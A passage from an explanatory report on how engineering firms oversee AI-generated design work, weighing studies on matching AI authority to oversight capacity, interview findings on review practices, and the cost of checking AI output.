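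Bosch and colleagues conclude that firms should not treat more autonomy as progress in itself. They propose that an organisation can rely on AI only as far as its testing, containment, oversight and staff skills match the authority it gives the system. An organisation that gives the system too much authority creates danger, while one that gives it too little creates needless work. They present this as a hypothesis for later studies to test. It is consistent with the retaining wall example, where software may close a footpath without asking anyone but may not decide how far the garden can sink.

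The ACEC Research Institute interviewed engineering executives, public clients, lawyers, insurers, software suppliers and licensing officials. Most expected better AI to raise the standard of oversight, because obvious mistakes would become rarer and the remaining ones harder to spot. The interviewees recommended that firms record why engineers accepted or rejected important results, without documenting every exchange with the software. A few said public clients had begun to add contract terms about AI, covering matters such as disclosure and confidentiality. But clients mostly cared about the quality of the work.

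Such statements are weak evidence of what firms will do. The institute chose its 21 participants for their experience and did not try to measure how common their views were. It belongs to an association whose members sell engineers' services, and it reports no figures for how long reviews take or how many errors they catch. A firm can still require an engineer to review every design while giving her less time for each one.

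One engineer in the study by Volpe and colleagues explained why firms might do this. Reviewing the AI's output took as long as doing the work, so the engineer preferred to work without AI. The tools have probably improved since then, but the difficulty remains wherever checking an answer takes as much thought as finding it. If a firm saves a lot of time on such work, it has either found a quicker independent check or begun to review less thoroughly. Its clients could find out which by asking how long recent reviews took and how many planted faults the reviewers caught.
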